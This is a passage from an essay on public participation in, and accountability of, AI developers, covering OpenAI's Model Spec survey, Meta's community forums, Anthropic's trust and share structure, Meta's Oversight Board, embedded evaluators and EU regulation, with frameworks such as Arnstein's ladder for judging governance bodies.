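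- **Political content for a broad audience (adopted).** The new wording makes clear that models may write such content about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it does not manipulate particular groups.
- **Political content tailored to particular people (refused).** Many participants wanted more of it, but OpenAI feared individual targeting on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults (postponed).** A large share of participants supported it, but OpenAI wanted more research and better safeguards first.

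OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious. Someone who ranks answers to a single user cannot see what a million personalised political messages would do to an election, and OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety. But the change it adopted only clarified an existing rule, while the two that would have allowed something new were deferred or rejected. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with the participants, so they could not correct any misunderstanding of their views.

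Less than two months later, in October 2025, Sam Altman revived the proposal by announcing that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He answered critics by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. In March 2026 OpenAI backed away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes the retreat to a new focus on business customers, and also reports technical problems in testing, such as difficulty removing references to incest. Neither supporters nor opponents of the proposal had a vote on either decision. OpenAI already intended to allow such content before it ran the survey, so it is hard to credit the participants even with the announcement.

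OpenAI made further use of the survey in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written for judging answers. The researchers then asked 982 people, most of them from the original survey, to rank new answers. When two answers differed in their score on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

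Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary and another is that it should include the Islamic context. The researchers also published a shorter set with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, which they admit often favours the dominant views. They offer both sets as tools for examining models, and state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

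The public can influence the Model Spec, but only OpenAI staff approve changes to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, that staff from several departments approve the final text, and that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback.

### Meta and the method from Zeguo

Meta's Community Forums use deliberative polling, the method residents of Zeguo used to choose sewer projects. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a forum on AI chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. James Fishkin, who had helped with the Zeguo poll, was one of the researchers behind the published results (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Most participants accepted chatbots that remember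 earlier conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it.

Zeguo's Party secretary promised in advance to follow the residents' ratings, whereas Meta promises only to use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions". On this point, an official in a one-party state gave the public more influence than an American company did. But his promise was easier to make because he was only dividing a fixed budget, while a general preference for openness about chatbots still leaves a company many ways to design them.

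In April 2024 Meta's governance director promised a forum like its first on AI in more countries (Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). That October the company held its second AI forum, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes their discussion of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and how far these should act on their own initiative. Rose, a Meta employee, had told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", and the second forum supports that.

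It is harder to find out what the forums changed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed public specification of how models should behave from Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI. A Spanish participant in the 2023 forum therefore has no detailed rulebook to check for her group's conclusions, while someone who answered OpenAI's survey can at least compare successive versions of the Model Spec.

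| Programme | What participants could do | Who had the last word | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Write principles and vote on them | Anthropic | One principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Depended on the funded team | OpenAI | An internal team, from 2024 |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | Rank answers and explain why | OpenAI's reviewers | Some changes to the text, and a follow-up study in 2026 |
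| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Discuss Meta's questions and answer a survey | Meta | A forum on AI agents in 2024 |

None of these programmes gave the public a standing right. A company that decided not to hold another round would owe nobody an explanation.

### Questions that nobody asked

These limits are common in AI projects that invite participation. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners involved. They found that most projects consulted people on details but did not let them make the main decisions. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Only 8 let participants shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values,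 57 did so only once.

Delgado and colleagues searched for projects that were designing an AI system, so their sample would not have included a community that rejected one at the start. Most of the projects were also much smaller than those of OpenAI or Meta. But the interviews suggest that the pattern is so common because researchers had little time and money, and their managers had usually settled the goals already. One researcher described participation in practice as "two hours", which was still "better than nothing".

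The AI developers' programmes have the same gap on a larger scale. The developers asked how a chatbot or an agent should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one or how quickly. In late September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary self-regulation accord at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an industry body to coordinate testing before release. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that executives and officials made these arrangements in private. The new body is modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, but unlike FINRA, it would not answer to a federal regulator. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

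The public clearly has views on the pace of AI, and a developer could ask about them with the methods it already uses. The developer might reasonably object that a survey of a thousand people cannot settle an industry's pace, particularly if its competitors ignore the results. That is a good argument for asking the question outside any one company. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the developers and national governments.

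### Participation without teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that participation lacks "teeth" when developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use. They ask what participants can do to ensure that a developer considers their views, and what people without an invitation can do to get one. In the programmes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, both groups can do very little.

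Like Philip Pettit, they object to power that depends on its holder's goodwill. They compare developers to benevolent dictators in this respect, but accept that developers are a less extreme case. For example, OpenAI changed its position on the erotica proposal twice in seven months for reasons that the participants could not influence.

Maas and Moreno Inglés propose a law that would put an independent person trained in stakeholder inclusion in the design process, to advise on whom to invite and check what the developers did with the answers. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. They consider the EU's AI Act too weak on participation, because it asks companies to involve outsiders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate". They do not want their proposed law to list which groups to consult, since hospitals,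 for example, may work very differently from one country to another.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks demands for participation in AI design go too far. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. He accepts these drawbacks where power is coercive and affects most of life, but thinks AI by itself does not have that kind of power. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. Their reply is convincing for a system that screens job applicants or benefit claims, but much less so for a chatbot's tone, which a user can change or avoid. A developer could therefore accept strong participation rights on some decisions without holding an assembly on all of them.

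### The case for voluntary programmes

Researchers have learned from these programmes how to ask the public for input. In Anthropic's pilots, people who were not shown example statements often proposed things outside the subject. At OpenAI, human researchers noticed that participants cared how a model responded to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the company's automated process had missed. Whoever runs a binding process in future will need this knowledge, and a company can collect it more freely while the stakes are low. This argument for the programmes weakens each year that the methods improve without the public gaining power.

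Public input can also improve models, as the lower bias of Anthropic's experimental model suggests. This gives a company a good reason to consult people even if it never shares control. Huang and colleagues noted that their method did not cover a company's organisation or governance, and warned that it could distract from work on those subjects.

The strongest defence is that nobody elected the participants. The companies recruited them, but people still chose whether to join. OpenAI's 1,000 English readers could not consent for hundreds of millions of users, let alone for people who use no chatbot. If a majority of the panel had forced OpenAI to allow tailored political messages, voters in other countries might have been harmed by the decision of strangers they could not remove. A company is right not to let such a panel make that choice.

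But a company can commit to a procedure without agreeing to adopt every result. It could promise in advance to publish each proposal that passes a set level of support, along with its answer and reasons. It could also commit to following the vote on a narrow question, as Zeguo did.

### Compared with one-party consultation

The closest similarity to Chinese practice is that the organiser chooses the questions and limits what the public can change. Officials in Zeguo drew up the list of 30 projects, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The Cyberspace Administration made concessions on training data but not on political content. OpenAI clarified a rule on political content after its survey but kept control of its highest-ranking rules.

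The clearest difference between Anthropic's programme and consultation in China is what people can do when the organiser rejects their ideas. Anthropic published the anonymised votes and the code, so a participant whose idea missed the cut-off can recalculate the result with a lower cut-off. She can also show the press what the company left out, or join a campaign for a law that takes the decision away from Anthropic. Her freedom to keep arguing does not come from Anthropic's programme, and the company cannot withdraw it. In China, Liu Ping went to prison after campaigning for officials to disclose their wealth.

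## Who can overrule or remove the leaders of an AI developer

When OpenAI refused its survey participants' request for more tailored political messages, the participants had nobody to appeal to. Some bodies do have power over the executives who make such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that chooses company directors, Meta has created one that can reverse its moderators' decisions, and the European Commission can now fine all three companies. Bovens's conditions for accountability describe what such bodies need to judge a decision. To overrule a powerful executive, they must also survive the executive's response, so it matters who appoints them and who can abolish them.

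### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's board had almost complete formal power. The directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business, but neither it nor any other investor could vote out a director. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

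He was back within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to lose money, because the company was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman left. An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

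Fortune (2026) describes a legal paper's argument that the directors harmed both their mission and the investors, since Altman stayed while the people most worried about safety left. The directors also explained very little, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without published evidence. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over, though perhaps not enough to change the result.

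The board gave way because employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them, though nobody overruled it in law. ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 100 million a week, could make no comparable threat and took no part in the dispute.

### What two attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. An earlier proposal would have left the charity mainly handing out grants.

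OpenAI needed two state officials not to object. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Both offices set conditions:

- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
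- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not also sit on the board of the business. One of them must be the committee's chair.

The power to halt a release could be more useful than the power to fire the chief executive, which the 2023 board used. Employees are more likely to revolt over losing a popular chief executive than over a delayed model, so the committee can oppose Altman without putting the whole company at risk.

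The committee's independence is harder to judge. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and observes the other board without a vote. Many of their colleagues sit on both boards, so they supervise decisions they helped to make. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company governs itself, because it does not have to publish much.

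For an ordinary release, a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene, but it has to know enough about the model to disagree with the people who built it.

OpenAI has since filed confidentially for its own share offering, Webull reported. New shareholders would not choose the directors unless the structure changed again, and the company must notify the attorneys general of significant changes.

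Very few people can sue over how OpenAI is governed. Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, asked a federal judge to block its conversion to a for-profit company, and she refused in March 2025. He could sue because he claimed that OpenAI had broken its promises to him. A ChatGPT user who thinks the OpenAI Foundation has neglected its mission to benefit humanity has no such claim, since enforcing a charity's purpose is mainly the attorney general's job.

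### Anthropic's shares and votes

Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares to the public at $83 each, in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic (2026)). The buyers paid some $93.5 billion and got little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
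|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees and founders | General matters, with one vote a share but at most 49.9 per cent in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has a single share | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
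| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost nothing |

The founders control the general vote through the special share, and that vote fills three of the seven seats on the board. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the special share, he and the other founders could have lost control of the general vote.

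Ordinary shareholders have influence only if the founders disagree. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

### The trust that elects most of the board

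The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four board seats. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company could hold it to its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust's power to choose directors was to grow with time and with the money the company raised. By February 2026, the trust could choose four.

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant in November. The other four were held by Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that they choose their own successors after notifying a committee of the board.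 Anthropic (2026) emphasises that they hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors.

A trustee who owns no shares can still have reasons to please the company, such as the prospect of a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But the same concern applies to regulators, and many governments make them wait before they can work for a company they regulated.

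The founders also helped to choose the first trustees, who choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees do not answer to users or to workers whom AI has displaced.

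### Could the trust remove Dario Amodei?

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves, because a company's board appoints its chief executive. They would have to persuade all four of their directors to outvote the three whom the founders control, and replace any who refused.

This requires the trust to keep its seats filled. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that this left three directors on each side, and that under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could not have voted to save his own job, but he could have settled an even split on other matters in management's favour.

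According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also needs approval from outside the trust. Without that approval, the trust would be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. The employees' Class E stock can settle certain disputes over one director, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a tie-breaker.

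OpenAI's employees decided a dispute between the company's board and its chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a small formal vote. Employees probably know more than any other group about what happens inside their company, but they work for the managers whose conduct may be in dispute, and many own shares that would lose value in such a dispute.

### What the trust can block and who can end it

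*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can stop company decisions. It would mostly have to do this through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic, in its prospectus, denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

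The trustees learn about some decisions early. For example, the company must tell them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, which gives them time to press the trust's directors to object. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, they also received reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release. But Frazier found no explicit rule that a dangerous release must go to the board, so the trust's directors might have to demand a vote.

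*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. The charter in force in October 2026 partly answered this by barring shareholders from converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public at the time, and loops presumed that the trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

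Anthropic's prospectus shifted concern from outside investors towards insiders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public investors could do much less alone, which protects the mission from shareholders who want quicker profits. The mission is less protected if the founders abandon it and their employees agree with them.

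Over several decades, control could shift from the founders to the trust, because the founders' share lapses when enough of them leave and the trust's does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but thinks its members are better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The trust's five members, who elect their own successors, would then control the company, and little could stop them if their judgement declined.

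### A duty few people can enforce

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people its conduct materially affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, but that under a public benefit charter they might have had to weigh more than the price.

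The experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) add that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Anthropic now publishes an annual assessment, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which covers five goals and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes there that she does not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, but the company chose the goals and assessed its own work.

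Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance these interests. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares. The directors must consider people such as a translator who has lost her clients to Claude, but she cannot sue to make them do so unless she owns shares.

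Suppliers can influence an AI developer without having a vote. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no general vote, and Anthropic depends on outside suppliers for computing power. Zinner found contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it misses its rent, but no evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, but its job offers helped decide who ran the company.

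### Meta's court for individual posts

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him. In 2020 the company nevertheless gave its Oversight Board, a panel of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, the power to order it to remove or restore individual posts. Meta has promised to obey these orders unless doing so would break the law. The Board can only make recommendations on policy, which Meta must answer publicly but may refuse.

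The Board used both powers after Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video in January 2023. Meta had left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the Board overruled the company and urged it to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but did not suspend the accounts. Even so, the Board is a check that Facebook lacked when its executives restored the Boston Marathon photograph.

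Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, who then helped it choose the other members. Later members are chosen jointly. A trust financed by Meta pays the Board's costs and can remove members for misconduct, but not for their rulings. This protects individual members well, but it protects the Board less well because Meta could let it close by not renewing its funding.

The Board also depends on Meta for much of its information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. By then, journalists had used documents from a former employee to reveal how large the system was. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme. Three months later the Board criticised the haste of the changes but could not reverse them.

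Meta's Oversight Board can rule on AI-generated images posted on Meta's platforms, but not on whether Meta should release an AI model. Unlike Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation, it has a procedure that an ordinary user can start. Users send the Board hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and it chooses a few dozen to rule on.

### Evaluators inside the building

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

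OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay, so a warning about a new model could come out after the model's release.

A review that METR published in October shows why redactions matter. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could learn this because METR was free to tell them, but they could not examine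 the examples themselves.

Bank examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or remove its managers, while METR can only publish its opinion and hope that a director, regulator or journalist acts on it. The company can also decline to renew the arrangement. But bank regulators usually keep their examiners' findings secret, so embedded evaluators may tell the public more.

### What governments can impose

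The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained each model and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or hire independent experts to do so, and interview staff who agree. If it finds a problem, it can require the company to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

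Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which is large but affordable for a company that has just raised more than $90 billion. Losing the European market would probably worry its executives more.

The Commission, unlike an evaluator, can act against the company's wishes, and it does not depend on the company for money. But it cannot dismiss an executive or stop a developer from training a model elsewhere and selling it outside Europe. Developers can challenge its decisions before the EU's courts.

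California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and refrain from punishing certain employees who warn of serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the whistle-blower protection may matter more than the fine. An employee who knows that the company has ignored a safety test can now tell officials, who would otherwise have no reason to investigate.

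The US government can sometimes remove a company's leader, but usually for misleading investors. In 2018 Elon Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years to settle a case about a tweet claiming he had secured the money to take the company private. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so the government could bring a similar case against its executives. Securities law would protect people who had bought Anthropic's shares on false information, but not a patient whom Claude had misled about a drug.

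Officials can also misuse their power over a developer. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of Claude. On 27 August a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. When China's regulators halted Ant Group's share offering after Jack Ma's speech, the company had no realistic prospect of such a ruling. Independent courts therefore matter to AI developers as well as to the people who want to restrain them.

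### Which checks the public can start

Formal power over the companies is spread unevenly:

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Whom it can remove | What it can know | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Its own trustees | Little directly, more through its directors | The directors it elects | Advance notice of some decisions | Uncertain, but founders and employees together can overrule it |
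| Anthropic's founders | Themselves | Most shareholder proposals | Three directors | Almost everything, as executives | Nobody outside, until too few of them remain |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Its own directors | Model releases, through its safety committee | Every director of the business | What the business reports, and what shared directors see | Its directors, under the eye of two attorneys general |
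| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and existing members, through a trust | Decisions on individual posts | Nobody | Mostly what Meta supplies | Meta, by not renewing the money |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement | Nothing | Nobody | Much of what staff see, within an agreed scope | The developer |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Sale of a model in the EU | Nobody | Documents, and the model itself | EU lawmakers |

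The bodies that can remove leaders all consist of insiders or people whom insiders originally chose. They can act quickly because directors do not need to prove a legal violation to remove a chief executive. Governments do need to prove a violation, but their officials do not owe their positions to the company.

People affected by an AI model can start some proceedings without a seat on any of these bodies. The Oversight Board handles posts, so it cannot help the applicant whom an AI model wrongly rejected. She could write to the trustees or the evaluators, but they would not have to answer. In the EU she could complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, or use data protection law to contest a decision that a machine made alone. The Commission also accepts complaints from companies that build on somebody else's model, and alerts from a panel of independent scientists, but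 her own complaint would not oblige it to investigate the developer.

A lawsuit is often the strongest option for a person harmed by an AI system. Derek Mobley, who says that Workday's recruitment software contributed to his rejection from more than 100 jobs, sued the company for discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge let him invite other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. If they win, the company may have to pay damages and change its software, but the ruling would not remove its executives.

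A lawsuit can also lead a company to change a product before a judge rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls. Regulators and journalists were also pressing OpenAI, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason.

Voters can replace some of the officials who supervise these companies. Californians and Delawareans elect the attorneys general who enforce the conditions imposed on OpenAI, and EU citizens elect a parliament that can strengthen the AI Act. A call-centre worker in Nairobi who loses her job to a chatbot cannot vote in any of these elections, and her government has much less influence over a company that could do without Kenyan customers.

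## How to design and judge an AI governance body

The bodies that supervise AI developers differ in who appoints them, what they can block and who can close them. Those differences suggest seven tests for any AI governance body, whether a company, a city or a parliament creates it. In the table, "leaders" means whoever controls the AI decisions that the body reviews.

| Test | People only take part | People can contest power |
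|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members? | The leaders | Voters, a lottery, or a body the leaders do not control |
| Who sets the agenda? | The leaders choose the questions | Members and outsiders can add questions, including unwelcome ones |
| Does anyone owe reasons? | The leaders explain a refusal if they wish | The leaders must explain a refusal to the people it affects |
| Does a decision bind? | The leaders may ignore it | The leaders must follow it unless an outside body releases them |
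| Who can punish or remove the leaders? | Other leaders, if anyone | Outsiders, by a known procedure |
| Are information and association independent? | The leaders supply the facts and can stop critics from organising | Members can gather their own evidence, and critics can organise |
| Who can abolish the body? | The leaders | Only a legislature, court or other outside body |

Google's ethics board failed most of these tests. *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who spent two years trying to get the board started. Its nine members came from outside the company, but they could not block a technology, and they saw only what Google showed them. In 2019, within about a week of the announcement, objections to one member led others to resign and the board collapsed. Nothing obliged Google to appoint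 new members and carry on. By Suleyman's account, the episode also discouraged Google's parent company from going ahead with a plan to give DeepMind a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

The test about reasons depends on who can demand them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes sorting rules on AI systems by whether they are binding and whether they create a duty for a public agency or a right for an affected person. If a hiring company must explain its software only to an agency, a rejected applicant has to rely on the agency to look into her case. If she has a right to the explanation, she can ask for it herself and challenge a bad answer in court.

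A body's results on the seven tests do not add up to a score, because passing six means little if the leaders can abolish the body when it displeases them. However, no single body has to pass every test. A court cannot set its own agenda, for example, but journalists and campaigners can find cases for it.

Public ownership does not by itself meet any of the tests either. Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a plan for the public to own 50 per cent of each of the largest American AI companies. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of the technology even then. If the president appointed the public's directors and they met in secret, citizens would own half of each company but still have no way to challenge its decisions.

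### Arnstein's ladder and the Democracy Levels

Scholars have been ranking forms of participation for decades. The best-known ranking is by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, describes eight rungs, from the bottom up:

1. **Manipulation.** Officials put people on advisory committees to win their support.
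2. **Therapy.** Officials treat the participants' attitudes as the problem to cure.
3. **Informing.** Officials tell people about a plan but give them no way to reply.
4. **Consultation.** Officials ask for views without promising to use them.
5. **Placation.** A few hand-picked citizens join a board, where others can outvote them.
6. **Partnership.** Citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone.
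7. **Delegated power.** Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular programme.
8. **Citizen control.** Citizens run the programme.

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. She calls the bottom two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She admits that the real world might have 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc.

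Her account of Philadelphia shows how residents can gain power. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for federal money, then asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won time to read it, and rewrote the section on participation. Residents gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, over $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the power to hold up a plan until the two sides had settled their differences. The city council kept the final veto. About fifteen of the first 75 cities in the programme came to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of them angry residents had demanded it. This is a reason to doubt that AI developers will give up control unless people demand it.

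*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers AI companies and regulators a newer scale, the Democracy Levels. It borrows from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. In the Democracy Levels, control passes from a single authority to a public process, such as a citizens' assembly. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

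| Level | What the public process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision when the authority chooses to ask | A panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure it fixed beforehand | The company adopts the panel's rules or uses its veto |
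| 3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible | The company must adopt the panel's rules |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and then binds | Every planned release of a new model triggers a panel |
| 5 | Decides when and how public processes run, through several bodies that check one another | Public bodies also decide what triggers a review of the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 public constitution and Meta's Community Forums at about Level 1, where the company has no duty to carry a result forward. On Arnstein's ladder, both would be consultation. Gilad Abiri points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment.

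Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but only Level 1 when it advises on policy. A high level can therefore apply to a very narrow set of decisions. It can also be insecure, since the board depends on Meta for funding.

The Party secretary's advance promise put the Zeguo sewer poll at about Level 2, above the AI developers' programmes. But the levels do not measure whether residents could have enforced that promise. Ovadya and colleagues partly address this in a separate checklist, which covers whether an authority can legally bind itself and whether outside watchdogs can hold it to its commitments. The levels help to judge how much of one decision the leaders have handed over, and the seven tests help to judge whether they could take it back.

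### How a high adoption rate can hide a lack of power

Companies and governments like to report how many suggestions they received and adopted. Suppose an AI developer receives 1,000 suggestions from the public. It has no objection in principle to 900 of them, such as clearer menus or better support for Swahili. The other 100 go against its interests, such as delaying a profitable model or letting outsiders inspect its training data.

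| Suggestions | Received | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to the developer | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Against its interests | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 271 | 27.1% |

The developer can truthfully announce that it adopted more than a quarter of the public's suggestions. The 270 may all be real improvements, but the developer had its own reasons to make them. Only the 100 unwelcome suggestions test whether the public can get the developer to do something it does not want to do, so their adoption rate, 1 per cent, is the measure of the public's power.

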